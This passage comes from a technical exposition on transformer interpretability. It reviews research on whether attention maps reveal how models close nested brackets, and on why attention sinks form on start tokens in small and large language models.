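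$$\frac{(1,0) + (1,0) + (-1,0) + (0,1)}{4} = \left(\tfrac{1}{4},\, \tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

The first number is the depth divided by the number of visible tokens, and the second is 1 divided by the number of visible tokens. Dividing the first by the second gives the depth, which is 1 here. The feed-forward layer combines the depth with the bracket's type, which it gets from the residual stream.

In the second layer, the value vectors have a separate entry for each combination of bracket type and depth. An opening bracket adds 1 to its entry, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1 from the same entry. A closing bracket at depth 1 therefore subtracts from an entry for depth 2, the depth of its matching opening bracket.

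| Token | Contribution in "[()" | Contribution in "([]" |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | nothing | nothing |
| First bracket | +1 for square, depth 1 | +1 for round, depth 1 |
| Second bracket | +1 for round, depth 2 | +1 for square, depth 2 |
| Third bracket | −1 for round, depth 2 | −1 for square, depth 2 |
| Average of all four | 1/4 for square, depth 1 | 1/4 for round, depth 1 |
| Next closing bracket | "]" | ")" |

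The inner pair disappears from the average, and what remains determines which bracket to close. The two strings have identical attention maps in both layers but different answers.

The model needs separate entries for different depths when more than one bracket is open. After "([()", the average contains a round bracket at depth 1 and a square one at depth 2. The last bracket has depth 2, so the feed-forward layer uses the entry for that depth and predicts "]". In effect, the average contains the whole stack of open brackets, although the attention map doesn't show it. This requires larger vectors than stack-like attention, which has to retrieve only one bracket. The value vectors need an entry for every combination of type and depth, while the size of the vectors in Yao and colleagues' network grows only with the logarithm of the number of types.

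Replacing the "[" in "[()" with "(" would change the next closing bracket from "]" to ")", while replacing the inner pair "()" with "[]" would leave it as "]". These interventions would show that the first bracket decides the answer and the inner pair cancels. The attention map would not show this, because all weights stay at 1/4 in both cases.

### The start token and the length of the string

Without a start token, this solution would have the same problem with repetition as the letter-counting models. Uniform attention gives the same average for "(" and "((", so the model must make the same prediction for both. If the depth limit is 2, that prediction is wrong for at least one of them, because another opening bracket can follow "(" but not "((". With a start token, the first layer's averages are $(1/2, 1/2)$ and $(2/3, 1/3)$, and the ratios give the correct depths of 1 and 2.

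The start token contributes to the depth count in the first layer, but its value in the second layer is zero. It had a different role in the models of Ebrahimi and colleagues, where heads attended to it when no bracket was open.

The claim about strings of any length also depends on where the model applies layer normalization. If we insert 1,000 more pairs into "[()", there are 2,004 visible tokens, and the square bracket's weight in the average falls from 1/4 to 1/2004. In Wen and colleagues' architecture, layer normalization restores this contribution to full size before the model adds the residual stream. They note that a standard GPT layer adds the two first and normalizes the sum. The open bracket's contribution then shrinks towards zero relative to the rest as the string grows, and the sufficient half of Theorem 1 no longer holds. For strings up to a fixed length, the contribution never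 falls below a fixed size, so this objection does not rule out uniform attention in principle.

The general conclusion also applies to larger models. Wen and colleagues point out that an additional layer can have a value matrix of zero, like the imaginary copying model, and pass on the residual stream unchanged, so any two-layer solution also exists in deeper models.

### Approximate balance in strings of limited length

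Theorem 1 assumes optimal predictions at every length, which no finite training run can guarantee. Theorem 2 covers models that are nearly optimal on strings of length $N$. It keeps the minimal first layer and assumes in addition that the second feed-forward network is not too sensitive, meaning that a small change in its input can change its output by at most a fixed multiple. The result is

$$\lVert S \rVert \le \frac{C}{N}\, P$$

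where $S$ is what a matched pair leaves behind when its two contributions do not fully cancel. $P$ is the size of the head's output, before normalization, on a certain short string of open brackets followed by one matched pair. The constant $C$ depends on the depth limit, the remaining error and the sensitivity of the feed-forward network, but not on $N$.

We would expect the factor $1/N$ from the pumping argument. A string of length $N$ has room for about $N/2$ matched pairs. If each pair leaves at most $CP/N$, together they leave at most about $CP/2$, however long the string is, so the open bracket can still affect the direction of the output.

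"Nearly optimal" is a severe requirement, however. Let $q$ be the probability that the next bracket is an opening one when both kinds are possible. The average squared error must not exceed

$$\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{k^2}\right)^{N} \varepsilon$$

for a small number $\varepsilon$. The proof needs such a low average because even the rarest string must have a small error, and a rare string hardly affects the average. With two types of brackets, $q = 1/2$ and $N = 28$, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is about $2 \times 10^{-34}$. A model that makes even occasional mistakes has a far larger error, so the theorem does not guarantee that it is close to balanced.

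A further corollary covers training with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. If the penalty is weak enough, the model that minimizes the sum of the error and the penalty is also approximately balanced. As before, training may not find this model.

### Two models that share a weight matrix

Theorem 3 addresses attempts to avoid the ambiguity of attention maps by examining the learned matrices instead. It applies to transformers in general, not just to those that close brackets.

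The theorem concerns any target transformer with $L$ layers and a larger transformer with $4L$ layers and random weights. With high probability, pruning the larger model (setting some of its weights to zero) can make it closely approximate the target, without training the remaining weights. This works because a large enough set of random numbers contains a subset whose sum is close to almost any number needed. The idea is related to the lottery ticket hypothesis that large random networks contain small subnetworks already well suited to a task.

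In the proof, the first $2L$ layers of the larger model reproduce the target, two for each of its layers. The other $2L$ layers only pass on their input and can be placed anywhere in the network. As a corollary, given two target models that compute different things and any weight matrix in the large random model, one can prune the large model to approximate either target, with that matrix identical in both pruned versions. Someone who examined only that matrix could not tell which pruned model it came from.

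The theorem assumes that no weight matrix in the target lengthens a vector, that the input vectors have length at most 1, and that the larger model's feed-forward networks have four layers. Wen and colleagues also modify layer normalization so that pruning can switch it off.

The corollary shows that such pairs of models exist, not that training would produce them. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the construction can place the chosen matrix in a layer that only passes on its input, where the matrix contains nothing specific to the task. The two models share one chosen matrix, so a researcher who compared all their matrices would find differences. Wen and colleagues accept this limit and say that their results do not contradict research that reconstructs how the parts of a particular model work together.

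Theorem 1 has a similar limit. It describes which attention maps a correct model with a minimal first layer can have, but ordinary training might still favour the stack-like ones. Wen and colleagues tested this possibility by training models from many random starting weights.

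## Closing brackets: the attention that training produces

Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, one head per layer and vectors of 50 numbers. The training strings had fewer than 28 brackets, of two types, nested at most 4 deep. Each test string ended in a closing bracket, and the model had to predict its type from the brackets before it. Only one type was correct, and every model was right at least 97% of the time.

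Most of the second-layer attention maps were not stack-like. Models that differed only in their random starting weights had different maps, and adding information about positions also changed the maps. The models did not need this information, since those without it also reached 97%. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed as uniform, and these exceeded 99%. Training can therefore find a solution with uniform attention, at least for short strings.

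### How much the maps differed

To compare two models, Wen and colleagues gave both the same string and added up the squared differences between their attention weights:

$$\mathrm{Variation}(A, B) = \sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - B_{ij})^2$$

Suppose a position can attend to four tokens. If one model gives them the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, this row adds $0.6^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.72$ to the variation. If each model puts all its weight on a different token, the row adds 2, which is the maximum.

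The test string was four nested pairs of square brackets followed by four nested pairs of round ones. The averages for the trained models come from 40 random initializations of each architecture.

| Second-layer maps compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Ordinary first layer, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Randomly generated maps | 2.85 |
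| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |

If training always led to the exact stack-like pattern, the variation would be zero. The maps of ordinary models vary almost as much as random maps, so these models can't all have been stack-like. The trained maps had little in common, but they could have differed more. Random maps tend to spread their weight over many tokens, which keeps them fairly similar to each other, whereas two maps that never put weight on the same token would have a variation of about 30 on this string.

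### Agreement under a restricted first layer

The value of 0.24 comes from models with the minimal first layer that the balance theorem assumes. Wen and colleagues supplied this layer's output directly instead of training the layer. The output is a vector with a separate entry for each combination of bracket type and depth. They suggest that this restriction narrows the range of solutions that training can reach.

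However, low variation does not make maps stack-like, since two models with uniform attention have a variation of zero. The 0.24 covers only models with the same encoding of type and depth. Even with that encoding, Wen and colleagues got clearly different maps when they changed the learning rate. They also tried two other encodings, one with separate entries for type and depth, and one that represents depth as a direction, as in Yao and colleagues' hand-built network. These produced different maps too, most of which were not stack-like.

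All three encodings contain the same information about each bracket, and the task was the same, so the differences between the attention maps must come from how the researchers represented the information and trained the model. Even a map that reappears in every run may reflect these choices rather than the only way to solve the task.

The restricted models are not an entirely fair test of whether training tends to produce stack-like attention, because the restriction rules out the exact pattern on some strings, such as "()([]". The ordinary models with position encoding had no such restriction, and their attention maps varied much more.

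### Other strings and a third layer

An appendix extends the measurements to more bracket types, greater depths and a third layer. These models had an additional connection around the normalization step and again exceeded 97% accuracy. The researchers compared the models' attention maps on 40 random strings of 19 brackets. Random maps have a variation of 3.33 on strings of this length.

| Bracket types | Depth limit | Layers in the model | Variation in layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
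|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.05 | 7.72 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.07 | 5.07 | 24.06 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.09 | 7.58 | – |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 0.06 | 5.56 | 23.59 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.18 | 9.31 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.23 | 8.43 | 25.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.18 | 7.00 | – |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.15 | 6.28 | 25.45 |

In the three-layer models, attention in the first layer was close to uniform, which explains why the maps agree there. Both hand-built solutions also use uniform attention to compute the depth. But uniform attention is equally useful for counting letters, so the map alone doesn't show that the layer computes depth.

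The variation is about 1.5 to 2.8 times the random value in the second layer and seven to eight times in the third. The maximum for strings of this length is a little under 40, so the third-layer maps must often have put most of their weight on different tokens.

Wen and colleagues found something similar when they repeated the original experiment on prefixes, strings that may stop while brackets are still open. The average variation was 11.92 with position encoding and 14.51 without it, but only 0.34 with the minimal first layer. The first two values were large because some models attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the beginning of the string.

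### Strings sixteen times as long

A model can be accurate on short strings without having learned a method that works for longer ones. Wen and colleagues therefore tested models with the minimal first layer on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. After ordinary training, accuracy on these strings was far from perfect.

The researchers expected balance to help because, under the theorem, a model of this kind must be balanced to be right at every length. To measure how far a model was from balance, they divided what a matched pair leaves behind by the size of the head's output on a short reference string, then averaged the result over bracket types and depths. Models with a larger average, or "balance violation", tended to be less accurate on the long strings.

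They then added a term to the training loss:

$$R(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert T(s \mid p_r \oplus s) - T(s) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is a training string, and $p_r$ is a complete group of $r$ nested pairs in front of it. $T(s)$ contains the model's scores for $s$ alone, and $T(s \mid p_r \oplus s)$ contains its scores for the same brackets after the group. The penalty is zero if adding the group doesn't change these scores. For example, the model should make the same predictions throughout "(()" whether or not "[]" comes first. The average is over random groups of up to four pairs, the depth limit. Models trained with this term had smaller balance violations and were more accurate on the long strings.

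This does not prove that better balance caused the improvement, because the penalty may have improved balance and length generalization separately. The penalty applies to the model's predictions, not directly to its attention, and it trains the model to ignore complete groups of brackets, which the long strings also require.

On prefixes, balance violation no longer predicted accuracy on long strings, although the added training term still reduced the violation and significantly improved the accuracy.

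### Why balance can reveal more than the map

The leftovers from matched pairs add up, as in the pumping argument, so a small imbalance may do no harm on the training strings but still ruin predictions on longer ones. Suppose that the open bracket contributes 1 to the head's output, while each matched pair leaves behind 0.02 in another direction. A string of 27 brackets with one still open contains 13 pairs, which together leave 0.26. After normalization to length 1, the open bracket's part of the output is still about 0.97. A similar string of 449 brackets contains 224 pairs, which leave about 4.5 if the attention scores stay the same. The open bracket's part then falls to about 0.22, and the next layer may no longer detect the bracket's type.

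The attention map doesn't show this difference. Another model could have the same attention weights but value vectors that cancel exactly, so that its pairs have no net effect. Two models with very different maps can also both be perfectly balanced. The balance violation combines the attention scores with the value vectors, so it measures what the head adds to the computation.

The measure leaves out the feed-forward layer, which also has to use the head's output correctly. The experiment also does not directly compare how well balance and the stack-like pattern predict accuracy. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that stack-like maps and accuracy declined together on longer strings, so a map's appearance can sometimes help indicate how well a model generalizes.

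### Trained models that do have stack-like attention

Other training runs have produced readable attention maps. Friedman and colleagues trained models on nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and a depth limit of 10. Their models had two layers with one head each, like those of Wen and colleagues, who used a different bracket setup. The first layer attended broadly, with extra weight on the first position, and the second layer gave most of its weight to the most recent unclosed bracket.

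The number of bracket types may explain part of the difference. In its simplest form, the uniform-attention solution needs an entry for every combination of type and depth. The experiment with two types and a depth limit of 4 needs 8 entries, which fit easily into vectors of 50 numbers. Friedman and colleagues' experiment, with 20 types and a depth limit of 10, needs 200 entries, but its vectors had only 32 numbers. Retrieving a single open bracket takes much less space. No experiment has tested this explanation, and the two studies also differed in string length and training method.

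Friedman and colleagues wanted to know whether a simplified account of the second layer would still describe the model on unfamiliar strings. They trained three models from different starting weights and simplified the attention of each in three ways:

- They reduced the queries and keys to the few directions that accounted for most of the differences among them in 1,000 training strings.
- They sorted the queries and keys into 16 groups each and replaced every vector with the average of its group.
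- They left the queries and keys alone but gave all the attention to the token with the highest score.

They then compared each simplified model with its original on familiar bracket structures, new structures and nesting deeper than 10 levels. Both the four-dimensional version and the version with grouped vectors matched their originals less closely on new structures and deeper nesting than on familiar structures.

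The errors on new structures help explain why. The simplified attention usually fell on a bracket too early by an even number of positions. Matching brackets always have an even number of brackets between them. The simplified vectors still distinguished odd from even depths, but had lost some of the finer information the model needed to choose between, say, depths 3 and 5. This loss had little effect on familiar structures.

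On deeper nesting, the original models correctly predicted about 75% of closing brackets at least 10 positions from their partners. A version reduced to eight directions did worse, failing in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original solved. A researcher who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated the model.

Giving all the attention to one token, by contrast, barely changed the predictions on familiar and new structures, including longer strings. If the other weights can be set to zero without changing the answer, the second layer does not need information from those tokens. This intervention supports the stack-like reading of these models, much as Muşat's hand-built maps supported his reading of the retrieval models.

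At greater depths, however, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original. In some of these cases, the original gave the correct bracket the highest weight but still predicted the wrong type, because too much attention went to other tokens. Friedman and colleagues note that the full set of weights may still explain such errors, even though the largest weight alone does not.

The models trained on computer code showed a similar weakness in one head that resembled an induction head. Simplifying that head alone reduced agreement with the original on repeated words to 75% for Java, the training language, and to as little as 61% for other programming languages. The simplified version therefore made the head's copying seem less general than it was.

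### A map that predicts the rule without carrying it out

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's attention on familiar strings can predict how it will classify unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 transformers, with one to three layers and two or four heads per layer, to classify strings with one type of bracket as valid or invalid.

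The training data fitted two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, the closing brackets must also never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and all models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. To find out which rule each model followed, the researchers then used strings such as "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

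*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, includes a two-layer transformer that checks whether brackets are nested correctly. The first layer uses uniform attention to compute the depth, as in Yao and colleagues' network, and its feed-forward layer marks positions where the depth is negative. The second layer collects these marks. The book cites a 2020 study by Bhattamishra and colleagues for the claim that trained transformers learn to simulate this algorithm. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, none of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule.

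At the end of the string, some heads clearly separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest by giving one group more attention. Models with such a head on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. The attention map therefore helped predict generalization, both among two-layer models and among three-layer models.

But these heads did not all help to apply the rule. Li and colleagues replaced the attention in all heads with uniform attention and repeated the test on unfamiliar strings. The effect depended on the type of head:

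- Violation-detecting heads attended to the positions where closing brackets were ahead. Without this attention, models followed the nesting rule less often.
- Sign-matching heads attended to positions in the same state as the end of the string. Because the unfamiliar strings had equal numbers of both brackets, these heads usually attended to positions without a violation. Without this attention, models followed the nesting rule *more* often.

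Sign-matching heads were much more common than violation-detecting heads. Among the models with at least one head that tracked violations on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both. The researchers suspect that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Removing heads one at a time, or replacing their output with an average, gave broadly the same result.

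The replacement also shows how much an intervention's effect can depend on the test data. On familiar strings, accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points on average, even though every head had uniform attention. The models may have fallen back on counting, which is possible with uniform attention and is enough for those strings. On unfamiliar strings, the effects were substantial. A researcher who had tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the attention hardly mattered.

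The result qualifies Wen and colleagues' pessimism. An attention map may help predict a model's behaviour even if it is a poor account of how the model works. But someone has to discover the connection between the map and the behaviour first. Li and colleagues could do so because they had hundreds of trained models and knew which rule each followed. A reader with one model and one map could not have told which heads supported the rule and which worked against it.

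### Looking for bracket depth outside the map

If attention maps vary so much, the vectors in the residual stream may be a better place to look for bracket depth. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) reports that a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, could recover the depth at each token. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

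Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, added an intervention. The models had one layer with four heads and learned languages in which each bracket type must balance separately but different types may cross, so "([)]" is correct. Such a language needs a separate count for each type, not a full stack. Singh trained a probe for depth, took the main direction $w$ that it used and removed this direction from the model's final vectors:

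$$h' = h - \alpha\,(w \cdot h)\,w$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the vector $h$ unchanged, and $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely. For six bracket types, the share of strings with every prediction correct fell to almost zero when the direction was removed, while removing random directions had no effect.

This shows that the final step depends on the direction, but it is weaker evidence about how the model computes depth. In these languages, a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth for its type is above zero. Any correct model must have that information in its last vectors, because the output scores come directly from them. Singh suggests intervening in the middle of the network as a next step, which would test whether earlier computation also uses this representation.

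### How far the results reach

Wen and colleagues count an attention map as interpretable only if it has the stack-like pattern. A map that is readable in another way, for instance because it connects each bracket to its partner, would still count as a departure. They also say that readable maps may be infrequent, but that their results do not rule them out. The models of Ebrahimi and colleagues and of Friedman and colleagues show that the frequency of readable maps can depend on the language and the architecture.

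Their main measurements also come from models with one head per layer. With several heads, one might have a readable pattern while the others do something different, and whether the readable one matters depends on how researchers test it. Wen and colleagues compare two seemingly conflicting 2019 studies of larger models. Kovaleva and colleagues switched off individual heads and found that the most important ones were usually not interpretable. Voita and colleagues removed heads while letting the rest of the model adapt, and most of the surviving heads had recognizable functions. The second method allows for cooperation between heads, but the adapted heads may no longer do what they did in the original model.

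Wen and colleagues' results also do not rule out reconstructing how the parts of one model work together. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes an attempt to do this automatically by converting trained transformers into programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The models were trained on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. The conversion succeeded for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which models generalized to longer inputs, and for none of the 3 on which they did not.

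This suggests another reason for the unreadable maps in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Their models did poorly on long strings after ordinary training, so some may not have learned a general algorithm that a map could reveal. But the evidence for this link is weak. The models failed to generalize on only three languages, so the difference could be due to chance, and the conversion also failed for five languages on which they did generalize.

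## Letter pairs with a trigger: heavy attention to a token that contributes nothing

The attention maps of the bracket models changed from one training run to the next, but large language models share a much more regular pattern. In many heads, almost every position puts most of its attention weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call a token that attracts weight in this way an attention sink.

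*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3. On ordinary text, this applied to 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. On random sequences of tokens, the shares were still 70%, 90% and 91%. The sinks disappeared from the two Llama models only when the text was one token repeated many times. All positions then had identical vectors, so the weight spread evenly over them.

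The softmax may explain this heavy attention, since it doesn't let a head give every token a weight of zero. When nothing in the text is useful, the head can leave the residual stream almost unchanged by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. BERT's separator token fits this description because it has large weights and short value vectors. The start token in one of the letter-counting models had a different role, because its weight encoded the count.

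A model can need a sink even if the sink has no content. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023 while trying to run language models efficiently on long streams of text. When they kept only the most recent tokens in memory, the prediction error rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens were dropped. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that also keeping four initial tokens was enough to prevent this.

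### Copying the letter before a trigger

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced the pattern in a one-layer transformer with a task called Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence begins with a start token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. Two rules determine the next character:

- After an ordinary character, it is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character. Guo and colleagues estimated these probabilities from letter pairs (bigrams) in Shakespeare's works.
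- After a trigger, which is "t", "e" or a space, it is a copy of the character before the trigger. For example, "hat" must continue with "a".

A feed-forward layer can store the letter pairs for the first rule, but the second rule requires attention. The copying head needs only one attention layer, unlike an induction head, because the character to copy is always one position back, so the head can find it by position alone.

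The model had one head and one feed-forward layer. Guo and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps, each with 512 new sequences of 256 tokens, and its predictions became nearly optimal. At triggers, the head concentrated its weight on the preceding character. At ordinary characters, most of the weight went to the start token, which also had the shortest value vector. Guo and colleagues plot these weights and lengths but don't give numerical values. In some sequences, trigger characters also served as sinks.

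Guo and colleagues then set each component's output to zero in turn. Without the feed-forward layer, predictions after ordinary characters fell to nearly chance level, while copying stayed much better than chance. Without the head, copying became worse than chance, but predictions after ordinary characters did not get worse, so none of the attention shown at those positions was needed for them. Guo and colleagues call the head "dormant" at ordinary characters and "active" at triggers.

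### A weight of 95% with almost no effect

Guo and colleagues also analysed a simplified version of the model. After an ordinary character, its scores for the next character are

$$\log p \;+\; \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta \;+\; \sum_k \frac{M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,u_k$$

The feed-forward layer supplies $\log p$, the logarithms of the correct probabilities, and the head supplies the rest. The start token has attention score $\alpha$ and value vector $\beta$, and all other tokens have an attention score of 0. $M$ is the number of characters so far, and $M_k$ is how many of them are the character $k$. The value vector of $k$ adds $\xi_k$ to $k$'s own output score, which makes copying possible. The vector $u_k$ has a 1 in the entry for $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

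Take an alphabet of just a, b and c, all ordinary, and the text "cbcca" after a start token. Suppose that the correct probabilities after "a" are 60% for a, 30% for b and 10% for c. Let $e^{\alpha}$ be 95. The start token then gets a weight of 95/100, and each of the five characters gets 1/100. If every $\xi_k$ is 4 and $\beta$ is (0.02, 0, −0.02), the head's output is

$$0.95 \times (0.02,\,0,\,-0.02) + 0.01 \times (4,\,4,\,12) = (0.019,\,0,\,-0.019) + (0.04,\,0.04,\,0.12)$$

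The start token gets 19 times as much attention weight as all the characters combined, but it contributes less to the output. The table shows the predictions in percent and the effect of two interventions.

| Version of the model | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer alone | 60.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| With the head | 60.1 | 29.5 | 10.4 |
| With the head, start token's value set to zero | 59.5 | 29.8 | 10.7 |
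| With the head, start token removed from the softmax | 43.0 | 21.5 | 35.5 |

Setting the start token's value to zero changes no probability by more than 0.6 percentage points. Removing the token ruins the prediction, because each character's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.2 and the frequent c gets a large bonus. As in the example with "the cats", the heavily weighted token matters because it keeps the other tokens' contributions small.

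The same weight has a very different effect at a trigger. If the head gives 95% of its attention to a preceding "c", it adds 3.8 to the score of c. In this simplified model, the feed-forward layer scores all letters equally after a trigger, so the probability of c becomes about 96%.

A head with a strong sink can have a negligible output only if the sink's value vector is short. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove the bound

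$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $v_s$ is the sink's value vector, $1-\varepsilon$ is the least weight it receives, $\delta$ is the greatest length of the head's output and $V$ is the length of the longest value vector. In the example, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $V = 4$ and $\delta$ is about 0.12, so the sink's vector can be at most about 0.34 long. Its actual length is 0.03.

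### How training produces the sink

When the feed-forward layer already predicts correctly after ordinary characters, anything the head adds from earlier characters makes the prediction worse. Those characters' value vectors can't shrink to zero because the head needs them for copying, but the error falls if attention weight moves to the start token. The more weight the start token has, the more harm its value vector can do, so training shrinks that vector. As the vector shrinks, putting weight on the start token does less harm. Guo and colleagues call this process mutual reinforcement.

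They prove each half of it for the simplified model. If the start token's value vector is held fixed with all its entries equal, the token's attention score grows roughly as $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$ with training time $t$. If the attention score is held fixed at a large value, the value vector approaches a vector with equal entries. Such a vector adds the same amount to every character's prediction score, so it doesn't change the predictions. With 64 characters, it is typically about an eighth as long as the random vector at the start of training.

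The theory does not fully explain why the weight becomes so large. It contains a whole family of perfect solutions, some with only moderate weight on the start token. In all of them, apart from a constant, the start token's value is

$$\beta_k = -e^{-\alpha} M_k\, \xi_k$$

In the example this gives −(0.042, 0.042, 0.126), and multiplying by 0.95 gives −(0.04, 0.04, 0.12), which exactly cancels the contribution of the five characters. But the proof treats the counts $M_k$ as fixed, and in real text they vary, so no single vector can cancel the contribution in every case. A heavy weight on the start token helps by making the remainder small.

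The transformer's error on both rules was close to its minimum after 1,000 training steps. The start token's weight kept growing and its value vector kept shrinking long after that, and its attention score levelled off only at around 100,000 steps. Two attention maps from the same training run could therefore have sinks of different strength, even though the model's predictions were almost equally good.

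Guo and colleagues tested the role of the softmax by replacing it with ReLU, a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights add up to 1. The model learned both rules within 200 steps, and the start token's weight stayed at zero. When they kept the softmax but left the start token out of the data, the first character did not become a sink. Triggers and punctuation seemed to become sinks instead.

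### The same behaviour in large models

In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found a head that formed a strong attention sink on Wikipedia articles but not on computer code. Setting its output to zero clearly increased the prediction error on code and had little effect on Wikipedia. They chose this head because its behaviour was easy to interpret. Another head in the same layer showed no difference between the two kinds of text.

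In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe an even closer match in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest. They call the head a real-world case of the Bigram-Backcopy task.

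Guo and colleagues also followed the training of OLMo 7B, a language model whose developers published intermediate versions. In one late layer, the first token and the full stop together soon received 90% to 100% of the attention, and their value vectors then became much smaller than those of other tokens. Mutual reinforcement predicts this pattern, but the observations don't show that one change caused the other. Guo and colleagues consider the evidence on whether the scores grow logarithmically in large models to be inconclusive.

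OLMo has no start token, so an ordinary word became the sink instead. Guo and colleagues shuffled a sentence and found that whichever word came first still became a sink. They suspect that meaning matters more than position, since punctuation also attracts attention weight. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) concludes instead that the sink doesn't depend on meaning. In its experiments, inserting a fixed token at a chosen position during training affected where the sink formed, but when that token was more than about 16 tokens from the start, the first token became the sink again.

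### Whether a transformer needs a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks can't be solved without an attention sink. In the paper's task, the model reads tokens containing random numbers. When it reaches a trigger, it must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding the start token. At every other position, it must output zero. For a single softmax attention layer, the weight on the start token must approach 1 at every non-trigger position as the largest error approaches zero.

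The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an ordinary token receives noticeable weight at a position where the output should be zero. In a short text, nothing can cancel its contribution, so its value vector must be almost zero. The start token can't cancel it, because the first position attends only to itself and must also output zero. If this holds for many tokens, two clearly different tokens can both have value vectors near zero. The head then produces nearly the same output for both at the trigger, where the correct averages differ.

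A single layer that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the task exactly with no weight on the start token. Ran-Milo also trained both kinds of model on sequences of 16 tokens, and only the softmax models developed sinks. For deeper softmax models, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head gave the start token almost no weight.

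Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks have a broader benefit. Too much mixing of information between positions can make the vectors in a deep network too similar to tell apart, and sinks limit this mixing by keeping many heads nearly idle. To test the idea, they changed one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much more when they removed the start token. But removing a start token that a model was trained to rely on may disrupt the model in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean test of mixing.

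Their account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. Barbero and colleagues confirmed this within the Llama 3.1 family, whose 405-billion-parameter version had strong sinks in about 80% of its heads. Gu and colleagues had compared five model families and found this trend only in Pythia. Even the 14-million-parameter Pythia model had sinks, so a model doesn't need to be very deep to have them.

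### Sinks that do contribute something

According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sinks consistently fall on tokens with little information, such as start tokens, punctuation and image background patches. But an uninformative token can collect information from other tokens in an earlier layer and pass it on. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast sink, and they found both broadcast and idle sinks in vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens.

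The first experiments used small models trained on two artificial tasks. When a head had to output nothing for some tokens, the value vector of the sink (the token that receives heavy attention) shrank towards zero. When the model had to add information from one selected token to every position, the sink's value vector was as long as those of other tokens. The attention maps for both tasks had the same dark column at the sink.

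In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while a group in later layers had vectors of normal length. Zeroing the short vectors hardly changed the model's final representation of the image, but zeroing the normal-length ones changed it substantially.

However, replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. The model used something from these sinks, but most of it was the same for every image, so the sinks behaved more like a constant added to every position than a summary of the picture.

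For language models, *Contribution Weights* (2026) disputes that sinks are passive. It reports that their value vectors consistently point against those of other tokens, as in the cancelling solution to the Bigram-Backcopy task. To test whether this matters, the researchers set the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They conclude that sinks suppress noise from tokens with small weights. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for idle sinks in vision transformers, since many small contributions can add up when an intervention covers almost every layer.

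*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process text, sound and video, found that the sinks' short key vectors also have a function. Setting the dominant entry of these vectors to zero reduced attention to the sinks and lowered performance on two benchmarks. Keys determine only where attention goes, so this result shows that the models depend on their sinks but doesn't show that they retrieve information from them.

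### Attention without sinks

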